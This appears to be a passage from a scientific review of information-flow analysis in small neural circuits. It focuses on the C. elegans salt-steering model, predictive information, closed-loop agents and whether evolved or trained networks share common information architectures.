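A trace is good enough when the researcher needs a shortlist of neurons to test. In the ten-neuron worm, a shortlist is hardly necessary, because silencing each neuron in turn takes only ten sets of simulations and silencing every pair takes 45 more. Traces are more useful in a living brain, where the number of possible combinations is huge and each intervention takes time or does harm. There, a ranking that explains only a fifth of the variation can still save many experiments, provided that a wrong guess leads to no more than one wasted test.

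The ranking is most trustworthy when it compares neurons in the same layer, when each candidate has a path to the output, and when the measure includes information that neurons carry jointly. In larger networks, the MNIST results suggest choosing several targets at once. Measuring information about both the behaviour one wants to change and the one to keep also helps. Venkatesh and colleagues got their best trade-offs by using the ratio of the two information flows, which avoids selecting neurons that matter equally for both behaviours.

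A trace alone still doesn't justify an irreversible intervention. Venkatesh and colleagues warn that their suggestions varied widely in how well they worked and that nobody should yet use the method to make real systems fair. A reversible trial, such as temporarily silencing a neuron, should come first.

A neuron with a low trace shouldn't be ruled out, because gates and encrypted signals can both have traces of zero. Measuring neurons in groups will find encrypted signals. Finding gates requires varying the suspected gate and checking whether the stimulus's effect on the output changes. Izquierdo and colleagues did something close to this when they presented the same salt step at different phases of the head swing, which revealed the influence of a rhythm that carries no information about salt.

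## Does the information come from the network or from its surroundings?

An intervention can show that a neuron matters to the output, but not where the neuron got its information. Suppose a lamp switches between on and off at every step. A neuron that copies the lamp's present state carries 1 bit about the lamp's next state, because the present state determines the next. Another neuron switches itself on and off in the same way and controls a second lamp. It also carries 1 bit about its lamp's next state, but it creates the pattern, whereas the first neuron picks it up from its surroundings.

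Predictive information is the information that present activity carries about a later stimulus. According to some theories, brains work by prediction, so researchers have taken predictive information as a sign that an organism is adapted to its environment. The two neurons above show why this inference is risky.

### Networks that drive and networks that listen

In 2020, two researchers built both kinds of system from three-neuron networks. They evolved 100 central pattern generators, networks that oscillate without input, and let each one drive a simulated environment. They then fed the recorded signals from these environments to 100 random networks, the passive perceivers, which could not affect what they received.

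The researchers recorded 500 trials of each system, starting the environment from a different state each time. They pooled the data from all moments and trials, then computed how much information the neurons carried about the environment's state 0.02 seconds later. The generators and the perceivers had similar amounts of this predictive information, although the generators' rhythm came from the network and the perceivers' came from outside it.

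Mutual information depends only on how often each network state occurs together with each later signal. Once the network and the environment oscillate in step, these co-occurrence rates can be much the same whichever one drives the other.

The researchers' remedy was to ask, at each moment, where the information could have come from. Let F be the future stimulus, N the network's present state, N′ its previous state and E′ the environment's previous state. Using partial information decomposition, which separates shared from unshared information, they computed three amounts:

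From the network = Red(F; {N′,E′}, N) − Red(F; E′, N)

From the environment = Red(F; {N′,E′}, N) − Red(F; N′, N)

From either = Red(F; N′, E′, N)

Red is the information about F that the listed items share, and {N′,E′} means the two previous states taken together. The first line takes all the information about the future that the network could have inherited from the previous step and subtracts what the environment could have supplied.

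At the start of a trial, the generators' information came only from the network. The environment soon began to vary with the network, and from then on either could have been the source. In the perceivers, the environment was the only source at first. This difference between generators and perceivers was visible only briefly, so an average over the whole trial hid it. To find the source of information in a system that has settled, a researcher has to disturb it, for example by starting, stopping or changing the stimulus.

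The researchers used Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy because they needed one that never gives negative amounts with four variables. Critics have pointed out that this definition can count equal amounts of different information as shared, so the "from either" amount is the least reliable of the three.

### Predicting the second of two numbers

The same researchers evolved 100 networks to compare two numbers. A network received a cue for 5 units of time, nothing for 10, and then a probe for 5. It had to output +1 if the probe was larger than the cue and −1 if it was smaller. Cues ranged from 3 to 11, and the probe was always one more or one less than the cue.

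If the cues are whole numbers and equally common, the probe has an entropy of 3.4 bits before the cue appears. Afterwards only two probes are possible, which leaves 1 bit. The cue therefore gives 2.4 bits about the probe, and any network that registers the cue "predicts" the probe to that extent. For an ideal network that copies the cue in a single step, the decomposition gives:

| Moment | From the environment | From either | From the network |
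|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the cue appears | 2.4 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Later, with the cue still present | 0 | 2.4 bits | 0 |
| During the delay, if the network keeps the cue | 0 | 0 | 2.4 bits |
| During the delay, if the network has lost the cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best evolved network followed this pattern. It classified every probe correctly but scored only 93.12% because its outputs were not exactly +1 or −1.

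The researchers then let the probe take any of nine values from 3 to 11. If all nine are equally likely after every cue, the cue gives no information about the probe. The measured predictive information during the cue fell significantly, but the networks still performed the task without further training and stored the cue as well as before. Only the relationship between cue and probe, which lies outside the network, had changed.

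### Random networks as a control

The researchers made a randomized copy of each evolved network by shuffling its parameters, to find out what evolution had added. They shuffled each type of parameter separately, such as time constants or input weights, so the range of values stayed the same. The shuffled networks could not do the task.

Over the whole task, however, the random networks had about as much predictive information as the evolved ones. They also carried the same amount about the probe while the cue was present, and in both groups all of it came from the environment. Both groups began the delay with similar amounts of information, but by the end the random networks had lost much of theirs. Evolution had added memory, which would not have been visible in the total or in the trace during the cue.

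A control of this kind would also be useful for the worm, because Izquierdo and colleagues compared the successful circuits with one another, not with random ones. A circuit with random connections would probably also pass some information about salt from the sensors to the interneurons, so a high trace in AIYL is not by itself evidence that the search tuned that neuron for steering.

Lamberti, Tripathi and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction in cultured cortical neural networks*, looked for predictive information in living neurons that had not been trained on any task. They grew cultures of about 50,000 rat brain cells, each on a plate of electrodes, and stimulated them for 20 hours at irregular intervals of at least a second. Eight of the cultures they analysed received electrical pulses at a single location, and nine received flashes of light that activated the whole network.

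The activity carried information about future stimuli. In the electrically stimulated cultures, this information peaked for stimuli 1.1 seconds ahead, which was also the most common interval between pulses. When Lamberti and colleagues replaced the activity during and just after each stimulus with activity from quiet periods, the peak disappeared. Most of the information about the next stimulus was therefore in the response to the last one. Anything that registers a pulse would show such a peak if the next pulse tends to follow 1.1 seconds later.

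Lamberti and colleagues conclude that random networks can predict. This is true by their definition, which requires only that activity reduces uncertainty about future input, but it doesn't show that the cells computed the timing.

Lamberti and colleagues did find signs that the network contributes something. Electrical stimulation gradually changed the connections, and prediction came to depend less on the memory of recent stimuli. Light had neither effect. The electrically stimulated cultures also achieved 67% of the best prediction possible given what they remembered, compared with 30% for the others. But their responses to stimulation had weakened by about half in the last hours, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the link between prediction and memory.

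### The salt changes that a worm actually meets

The mix of stimuli in the surroundings also affects a trace. With a uniform mix, the model worm's neck carried more information about small changes in salt and about increases. The changes the worm met while steering freely were mostly close to zero, with more increases than decreases, because it spent most of its time moving across the gradient or towards the peak. When Izquierdo and colleagues used this mix, the neck's specific information was spread much more evenly across the stimuli, although the circuit was the same.

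The reason lies in the formula for specific information, which measures how far a response reduces the surprise of a stimulus. In a deterministic network, each stimulus s always produces the same response r, so p(s|r) = p(s)/p(r). Putting this into the formula cancels p(s) and leaves

I(S=s;R) = log₂ [1/p(r)]

The specific information about a stimulus therefore equals the surprise of the response it produces. A response carries little information when many stimuli, or common ones, produce it.

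Suppose an invented neck responds differently to each of two small salt changes but gives a single response to two large ones.

| | Probability in uniform mix | Specific information | Probability in natural mix | Specific information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each small change | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| Each large change | 1/4 | 1 bit | 1/6 | 1.58 bits |

In the natural mix, a large change starts with a surprise of 2.58 bits. The response leaves two candidates, so it removes 1.58 bits and 1 bit remains. A small change starts with a surprise of 1.58 bits, and the response removes all of it. The response removes the same amount in both cases because the rarity of large changes exactly offsets the neck's failure to tell them apart.

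The mix of stimuli also changes the average information. The invented neck preserves 75% of the stimulus entropy in the uniform mix and 83% in the natural one, so the claim that the real model preserves about half of the sensors' information depends on the mix as well as on the bins.

Izquierdo and colleagues say that the more even result is consistent with a network optimised for the statistics of its environment. In the invented example, the natural mix of changes makes all three responses equally common, which is the most informative way to use them. But the search rewarded worms for reaching the salt, not for carrying information, and the worm's own steering partly determines the mix. The circuit may suit the mix because the search adapted the circuit to it, or because a worm that steers this way tends to meet such changes.

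Whether the neck responds differently to two changes in salt doesn't depend on how common those changes are, so the finding that it separates small changes more finely than large ones is secure. The conclusion that moving across the gradient is most informative is weaker, because it relies on treating rare and common changes alike.

### What open-loop tests leave out

In both tests of the worm, the experimenters chose the changes in salt. A crawling worm partly creates the changes it senses, because each turn affects where its head goes next and what it tastes there. Researchers call this information self-structuring. Izquierdo and colleagues acknowledge that their open-loop analysis leaves it out, and they list a closed-loop analysis as future work.

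In a closed loop, the neck's movement can carry information about salt either because salt caused the movement or because the movement brought the head to saltier ground. Mutual information is symmetric, so its size doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

In the open-loop tests, the head-swing rhythm carries no information about salt, because the experimenters choose the salt changes independently of it. But when a worm crawls across a gradient, salt changes fastest when the head points furthest to one side, and hardly at all when the head points along the path. The phase of the rhythm would then carry information about the size of the change, even though the rhythm has no input from the sensors.

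The method for separating the network's information from the environment's doesn't yet solve this problem. It requires either the stimuli or the activity to have a fixed distribution over time, but in a closed loop each depends on the other. Closed-loop systems were left for later work.

Feedback also determines whether a response is any good. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, studied networks that push a sliding mass towards a target. At each step, the mass's velocity is added to its position, and the network's push is added to its velocity. The push is roughly

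u = −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity

where k₁ and k₂ describe how strongly the network reacts to each. When the mass swings back and forth around the target, the size of the swings changes at each step by a factor of √(1 + k₁ − k₂). If k₁ is 0.1 and the network ignores velocity, the factor is 1.05, and the swings grow about elevenfold in 50 steps. If k₂ is 0.3, the factor is 0.89 and they shrink to less than 1% of their original size. The network alone has no such factor. It belongs to the network and the mass together.

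Ger and Barak trained two identical networks of 100 neurons. One learned by pushing the mass, while the other learned in open loop to imitate a trained network's responses to random inputs. The second network's imitation errors fell, but partway through training its performance with the mass suddenly got much worse, then recovered. Both networks ended with similar values of k₁ and k₂, so open-loop training did not prevent a good solution. But a network's open-loop responses can get closer to the correct ones while its behaviour gets worse, and an open-loop trace would not reveal this either.

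The sensors in this task measure position but not velocity, so the network has to infer velocity by comparing successive positions. A neuron's information about velocity therefore depends both on the surroundings, which supply the positions, and on the network, which has to store them.

### Two agents measured in closed loop

Candadai argues that an analysis of behaviour should include interactions between the network and its environment as well as between neurons. An earlier study, *Information Bottleneck in Control Tasks with Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo, 2017), did this with a simulated agent that balances a pole by sliding left and right. The agent had seven visual sensors, two neurons that fire in brief spikes, and two motor units. Of 100 evolutionary searches, 99 produced agents that scored over 99%.

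Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo measured information about the pole and the agent's movement while the agent was balancing. In the ten best agents, the neurons' firing rates carried less information than their voltages, as expected if spikes discard detail. But the motor units carried more information than the firing rates that drove them. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo attribute this increase to action, since the motor units move the agent, which affects the pole.

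This is plausible, but the same increase could occur without any effect on the pole. The motor units smooth the firing rates over time, so they can retain information that the current rates have lost. Their activity is also continuous, so its values can spread over more bins. A rate computed from a short window of spikes can take only a limited number of values.

The study also found that a neuron's voltage carried more information about the pole's angle within single trials than across all trials together. Suppose a neuron is active only when the pole leans left in one trial, and only when it leans right in another. It carries 1 bit in each trial but none when the trials are pooled, because an observer then doesn't know which direction the activity signals. In closed loop, each trial has its own history of actions and inputs, so a pooled trace can hide information that is available within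 a single trial.

To separate the effects of input from those of action, researchers can record what an agent senses and replay it to a copy that cannot act. Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016), in *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, did this with a simulated wheeled robot. Its network had three oscillators, whose connections kept changing as the robot moved. In each trial, the robot could approach either of two lights. It tended to prefer one for several trials and then switch.

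Aguilera and colleagues simulated the robot for 1,000 trials, then fed the recorded inputs to a copy whose motors had no effect. A deterministic network given the same inputs and starting state would repeat the same activity, so the comparison is informative only if the copy starts from a different state. The simulations began from random states.

They traced information about which light the robot would reach at the end of the sixth trial in a series:

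| | Robot that acts | Copy that only receives |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillators | Rises during each approach to a light, then fades | Similar, but slightly lower |
| Connections | Builds up over the six trials | Almost none |

The input was enough to produce most of the information in the oscillators. The information in the connections, however, was about a choice that the robot had yet to make and that the connections helped to determine. The copy's connections had no influence on the recorded choices, so their failure to predict those choices is not surprising. Transfer entropy from the connections to behaviour also fell in the copy, while transfer entropy from behaviour to the oscillators persisted or grew.

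Aguilera and colleagues take this as evidence that the robot's preferences arise from the network, body and environment together. The comparison covers only one robot from one evolutionary search, but it shows which information a recorded input can reproduce and which requires the agent to act.

### Which findings about the worm should hold in closed loop

The worm's circuit follows the same equations whether the salt changes come from an experimenter or from its own movements. If a researcher recorded the salt changes a freely moving worm met and replayed them to the same circuit from the same starting state, every neuron would behave exactly as before. Findings about how the circuit responds to a given input should therefore also hold when the worm moves freely. These include the saturation of AIYR, the transfer of voltage across the AIZ gap junction, and the gates in the motor neurons.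 Izquierdo and colleagues also matched the range of their test stimuli to the changes the worm meets while steering, so the tests kept the neurons within their usual conditions.

The amounts and durations of information are less likely to hold in a crawling worm. In the step test, salt changes once and the circuit has time to settle. A crawling worm keeps meeting new changes while its neck is still responding to earlier ones. The neck's response to a step lasts for more than half a cycle of the head's movement, so the neck's movement reflects the recent history of salt changes. A closed-loop trace of information about only the current change could therefore be low even if the neck carried a lot of information about that history.

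## Do networks that solve the same task share one pattern of flow?

Most of the findings about the worm came from tracing one circuit, the best of the 27 that steered well. A living worm might use a different solution. Izquierdo and Beer's searches produced widely different connection strengths, so a route that carries information in one circuit could be missing from another. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore traced the whole ensemble and concluded that the successful circuits share one information architecture. If so, biologists could learn how a behaviour works without measuring every connection in every animal. But traces can also look alike because of how researchers compare the networks, or because of features they built into every network.

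### How to compare an ensemble

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Run the same search or training procedure many times from different random starting points.
2. Keep the networks that perform the task well.
3. Present the same stimuli to every network and compute the traces with the same bins.
4. Match the neurons by role, not by name.
5. Average the matched traces and measure how widely they spread around the average.

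Matching neurons by role matters because the search treats left and right alike. Suppose AIYL carries 80% of the information about salt and AIYR 20% in one circuit, and the figures are reversed in the next. Averaging by name gives 50% for both neurons, which describes neither circuit. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore called the AIY neuron with more information the primary one, whichever side it was on. They labelled each AIZ neuron by the AIY neuron that synapses onto it. They sorted the motor neurons by the phase at which each carried the most information and by the total each carried.

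Many trained networks have no anatomy to help match the neurons of one network to those of another. The ten neurons of a fully connected hidden layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's behavior. One option is to rank the neurons by how much information they relay from input to output. Hintze and Adami's greedy search does this for networks without loops, and *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (2025) extends the method to recurrent networks. Another option is to compare statistics instead of matching neurons. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami counted how often different kinds of logic gate occurred across hundreds of evolved circuits, then disabled gates to measure how much each one contributed to the task.

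### Different parameters, similar traces

To find out how much the worm circuits differ, Izquierdo and colleagues treated each as a point in a space with an axis for every parameter. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first three directions accounted for 52.1% of the variance, and the points formed no clear clusters. Most connection strengths varied across the whole range the search allowed.

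This is good evidence that the parameters vary, but weaker evidence that the circuits don't fall into groups, since the three directions leave out almost half the variance.

The traces were much more alike. On average across the ensemble:

- One AIY neuron received information from the sensors through its synapses and carried much more of it than the other.
- The information passed from this neuron to the AIZ neuron on its side, then across the gap junction to the other AIZ neuron, and the two AIZ neurons carried similar amounts.
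- Each motor neuron carried more information at some phases of the head swing than at others.
- The neck preserved about half of the sensors' information, with more about small changes in salt than large ones and more about increases than decreases.

The circuits differed most in the motor neurons, where the best circuit was an outlier, but were similar again in the neck. Izquierdo and colleagues wrote that they had found "a single information flow architecture". They suggested that the universal principles of nervous systems may lie in such patterns rather than in physiological details, which can vary greatly between individuals.

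### What the labels and the wiring guarantee

Some of this agreement would appear in any ensemble, because the AIY neuron with more information is labeled primary, which guarantees that the primary neurons have the higher average. If each neuron's information were a random number between 0 and 1, the primary neurons would average 0.67 and the others 0.33, so only the size of the gap can be evidence of a real imbalance.

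One way to test this is to pair up neurons at random and compare the result with the real pairs. The counts that Izquierdo and Beer published make a version of this test possible. They classified all 54 AIY neurons in the ensemble by their responses to steps in salt:

| Type | Response | AIY neurons | Circuits where it accompanies a type D neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 6 | 6 |
| B | To increases only, or to decreases only | 10 | 9 |
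| C | To both, in the same direction | 12 | 9 |
| D | To both, in opposite directions | 26 | 1 |

In 24 of the 27 circuits, exactly one of the two AIY neurons was type D. Randomly pairing the same 54 neurons would produce about 14 such circuits on average, and would produce at least 24 less than once in 10,000 attempts. The imbalance is therefore real, though the labels may exaggerate it.

Izquierdo and colleagues prefer the explanation that one such neuron is enough, so the search has fewer values to tune. This can't be the full explanation if it means that the search leaves the second neuron to chance. Types C and D differ only in whether the synapses from the two sensors have the same sign or opposite signs, so chance should produce them about equally often, but the actual counts are nine and one. Something may work against a second type D neuron, although the sample is small.

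The average gap also hides differences between circuits. Suppose there are 50 equally likely changes in salt and each neuron distinguishes as many of them as its type allows. A type D neuron then carries 100% of the information, and a type B neuron, like a single sensor, carries 59%. A type C neuron carries 82%, because the only changes it cannot distinguish are an increase and a decrease of the same size. The gap between the two AIY neurons would be 100 percentage points in six circuits, 41 in nine and 18 in another nine. The average over the whole ensemble would be about 43 points, and neither the average nor the standard deviation would show these three groups.

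Real neurons saturate, so they carry less information than these figures. Even so, the circuits with a type C neuron fit poorly with the claim that only one AIY neuron combines information from both sensors. When Izquierdo and Beer silenced one AIY neuron at a time, most circuits steered badly, but some still found the salt.

The evidence for evenness in the AIZ layer is better. Sorting could not have produced it, because the AIZ neurons are labeled according to the AIY layer. There is also evidence that averaging did not produce it by hiding differences within circuits, as could happen if the better-informed AIZ neuron were on the primary side in half the circuits and on the other side in the rest. All 54 AIZ neurons were type D. On average, a single AIZ neuron responded to 83% of the range of salt changes that its pair covered together, compared with 65% for an AIY neuron. Silencing either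 AIZ neuron also made steering substantially worse in every circuit.

The circuits all share one wiring diagram, which explains much of the common route. As in the best circuit, the gap junction is the only path by which an uneven AIY layer can supply an even AIZ layer. The route across the junction therefore follows from those two findings and should not count as a third point of agreement. The dorsal and ventral gates also have to alternate, because the model gives the two halves identical parameters and sends them the rhythm in opposite phases. Their alternation is therefore not evidence about the circuits, although the depth of the gating is.

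In a typical circuit from the ensemble, the stronger of the two gap junctions is also the one that transfers more information. The junction between the AIY neurons was usually weaker than the one between the AIZ neurons, with a median strength ratio of 0.69, and the AIZ junction had the larger effect on the neurons' responses in 24 of the 27 circuits. In the best circuit, the AIZ junction transfers more information although it is weaker, which suggests that connection strengths are a poor guide to flow, but the ensemble weakens that argument.

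Izquierdo and colleagues traced only the best performers from their 100 searches, leaving out 17 circuits that failed and 56 that did moderately well. Tracing those circuits too could help separate the effects of the wiring from those of good steering. If they had the same uneven AIY layer and even AIZ layer, the pattern would come from the wiring and the search rather than from anything good steering requires.

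### Mirror-image circuits

Two circuits can have identical traces even when their neurons respond in opposite directions. If the ON neuron's outputs are reversed, it still carries 1.5 bits, because the reversed outputs group the stimuli in the same way. Its specific information about each stimulus also stays the same.

The worm model's equations extend this from one neuron to a whole circuit. The output curve has the property that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). If a researcher reverses the signs of the bias and the input weights of both AIY neurons, each output changes from z to 1 − z. With bins of equal width, its mutual information with salt stays the same. If the weight w of the synapse onto AIZ also becomes −w, the AIZ neuron receives

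−w(1 − z) = wz − w

This differs from the original input, wz, only by a constant, which a change in the AIZ neurons' biases can cancel. The AIZ neurons then respond exactly as before, so the worm steers the same way.

The same procedure works for the AIZ pair. Reversing the AIY neurons, the AIZ neurons, or both therefore gives each circuit three mirror images, provided the new biases stay within the limits of the search. All four circuits have the same traces but differ in which synapses excite and which inhibit.

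Izquierdo and Beer noted that the three synapses between a sensor and a motor neuron can have eight combinations of signs, and that knowing which part of the rhythm makes the motor neurons sensitive would rule out half of them. The remaining four correspond to a circuit and its mirror images. In the best circuit, AIZL inhibits the left-hand motor neurons and AIZR excites the right-hand ones, yet an increase in salt makes the turn shallower through both pairs.

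### A second search of the same circuit

Signs matter to anyone who wants to know which solution the living worm uses. Hironaka and Sumi searched the ten-neuron circuit again, both with and without the requirement that AIY inhibits AIZ, as physiologists have found in the worm. By chance, AIY also inhibited AIZ in the best circuit from the unconstrained search. The two best circuits differed in the synapses from ASER, the sensor that responds to decreases in salt:

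| | Best unconstrained circuit | Best constrained circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ASER on AIY | Excites | Inhibits |
| Effect of AIY on AIZ | Inhibits | Inhibits |
| AIZ when salt falls | Less active | More active |
| Steering score | 0.855 | 0.877 |

Hironaka and Sumi attribute the small difference in score to the particular circuits the searches happened to find, not to the constraint. The unconstrained search also produced high-scoring circuits in which AIY excites AIZ, as it does in the circuit Izquierdo and colleagues traced. A circuit can therefore steer well whether AIY excites or inhibits AIZ.

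In recordings from living worms, AIZ becomes more active as salt falls. Of the two best circuits, only the constrained one reproduces this. In that circuit, ASER inhibits AIY, which releases AIZ from AIY's inhibition.

Information traces would probably not have distinguished the two circuits in this way, though this is an inference, because Hironaka and Sumi computed no mutual information. The circuits came from separate searches and are unlikely to be exact mirror images, so their traces would differ somewhat, but the direction of AIZ's response would not contribute to the difference. A biologist with only the traces could not tell which circuit matched the recordings, but could tell from a plot of AIZ's activity.

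The routes in the two circuits are harder to compare. The constrained circuit's route is much like the one from 2015. Hironaka and Sumi call the signalling pathway in the unconstrained circuit "largely different", although it controls the neck in a similar way and blocking the gap junctions changed the turning angle in both circuits. The unconstrained circuit is a counterexample to the single architecture if its signals pass through different neurons, but not if they pass through the same neurons with opposite signs.

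Reversing only one set of synapses changes behaviour much more than moving to a mirror image does. Hironaka and Sumi took the best constrained circuit and changed only the synapses from ASER to AIY, from inhibitory to excitatory. The model worm then usually steered away from the salt peak. Living worms similarly prefer lower salt when they grew up at a lower concentration than the one around them now. Hironaka and Sumi propose that growing up in lower salt reverses the same synapses in the animal.

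This change would reduce the mutual information, but perhaps only slightly. Rising and falling salt now both increase AIYL's output, which makes it a type C neuron. In the idealised case of 50 equally likely salt changes, its information would fall from 100% to 82%, even though the worm's preference reversed completely. A trace of information about only the direction of the salt change would show the effect far more clearly, falling from 1 bit to 0.

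### A larger wiring diagram

Changing the wiring is a stronger test of whether a pattern comes from the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, evolved the same steering behaviour in a larger network based on the worm's wiring diagram, with interneurons that the ten-neuron circuit leaves out. They also gave ASEL the all-or-none response of the living cell. Of their 300 models, 108 steered well enough for further analysis.

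These models agreed with one another in several respects, but not always with the earlier ensemble:

| | Ten-neuron circuits | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| AIZ neurons | Both respond to increases and decreases | AIZL responds to both, while AIZR barely responds |
| AIY neurons | Usually one responds to increases and decreases in opposite directions | AIYL responds to both in the same direction in 87 of 108 models |
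| Motor neurons | Dorsal and ventral neurons are sensitive in turn | The same |

Chen and colleagues didn't compute mutual information, but a neuron whose output barely changes carries little information when the bins have equal widths. The two AIZ neurons would therefore almost certainly carry unequal amounts. So the even AIZ layer, one of the most consistent features of the smaller circuits, is not necessary for this kind of steering. Chen and colleagues changed the sensors and the neuron equations as well as the wiring, so we can't tell from the comparison which change caused the difference.

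The gates in the motor neurons look much more general. Izquierdo and Beer required the dorsal and ventral halves of the circuit to be identical. Chen and colleagues did not, and the real wiring is asymmetrical. Their search still found parameters that made the two halves behave almost symmetrically. However, their model assumes that the rhythm reaches the dorsal and ventral motor neurons in opposite phases.

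### Agents that catch circles and balance poles

Circuits in simulated agents with fully connected neurons can differ more than the worm's, which are limited by its anatomy. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, evolved agents that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. They ran 100 searches for each network size from one to six spiking neurons and found that two neurons were enough.

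Instead of matching neurons between agents, Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo asked whether each agent used different patterns of flow for the two shapes. They measured transfer entropy between the spiking neurons in each of 48 trials, half with circles and half with lines, and grouped the trials with similar patterns. They then computed

specialisation = 1 − (smallest number of groups that do not mix the two shapes) / 48

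If all the circle trials form one group and all the line trials another, the value is 1 − 2/48, or about 0.96. In the best agent with three neurons, one neuron was inactive while the agent avoided lines and became active when the agent made its final adjustments beneath a circle.

Every agent with the maximum specialisation performed well. Most agents that scored at least 90% were highly specialised, but some had a specialisation as low as 0. Separate patterns for the two shapes are therefore common among good agents but not necessary for good performance.

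Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo's further conclusion that specialisation is sufficient for good performance is too strong. An agent that caught every line and avoided every circle could have two completely separate patterns and a very low score. The searches would have discarded such an agent, so its absence from the ensemble is not evidence that it couldn't exist. Two agents with the same specialisation can also have different patterns of flow, because the measure of specialisation compares trials within one agent.

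The pole-balancing agents of Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo had more similar patterns of flow. In all ten of the best agents, information fell at the firing rates and rose in the motor units. Part of this similarity comes from the agents' design, because spikes usually discard detail whatever the connection strengths. Shuffling the agents' parameters would be a useful control, as it was for the networks that compared two numbers.

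Where the design constrains them less, successful networks can differ completely in how information flows. Among Bohm and colleagues' networks for recalling earlier bits, one that performed perfectly passed the bits unencrypted from neuron to neuron, while another encrypted them throughout. Among the agents that compared two sizes, some stored the first size in their neurons and others stored it in their position. Neither ensemble has one common route. The successful networks share only the task's requirement that the information still exist somewhere when the decision depends on it.

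### Evolution and backpropagation

Evolutionary searches produced all the agents and worm circuits compared so far, so some of their shared patterns could come from the search method. Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, tested this with recurrent networks. They trained some by evolution and others by backpropagation, which calculates how each connection contributes to the error so that gradient descent can adjust it. They measured the transfer entropy from one group of neurons to another.

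The two methods produced networks with similar distributions of connection strengths and similar overall performance. But Hintze and Adami found that the evolved networks concentrated information transfer on small groups of neurons significantly more. The evolved networks also withstood random changes to their connections better.

Circuits in the worm ensemble had similar flow even though their parameters were very different, while networks here with similar weight distributions had different flow. These results are compatible because networks with the same mix of strong and weak connections can still differ in which neurons those connections join. Together, the results suggest that neither similar weight distributions nor similar performance reliably indicates similar flow.

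Selection may explain why the evolved networks were more robust. An evolutionary search keeps making mutated copies, so a network whose copies still work tends to leave more successful descendants. Ordinary gradient descent applies no such pressure. Concentrated flow may also contribute to robustness, since Bohm and colleagues found that networks with more arrows in their flow diagrams lost more performance when mutated. Both explanations rest on correlations, and nobody in these studies changed the flow alone to test its effect on robustness.

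Networks trained by the same method can also differ. In two of the exclusive-or networks in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021), one hidden neuron had unusually high unique information and resembled a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Averaging over the five networks trained at each difficulty level would have blurred the difference between these two and the rest.

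Five networks are also too few to establish how common such a solution is. If one solution in ten differs from the rest, an ensemble of five will not include it 59% of the time, an ensemble of ten 35% of the time, and an ensemble of 27 about 6% of the time. Even if all 27 worm circuits had used the same route, up to a tenth of the circuits the search can produce might use another.

More runs of the same search would reduce this uncertainty, but the results would still reflect the search method's bias toward certain kinds of solution. To learn which patterns the task requires, a researcher would have to vary the training method and the wiring as well as the random starting point. For the worm, the most direct experiment would be to train the ten-neuron circuit by gradient descent and see whether one AIY neuron still carries most of the information.
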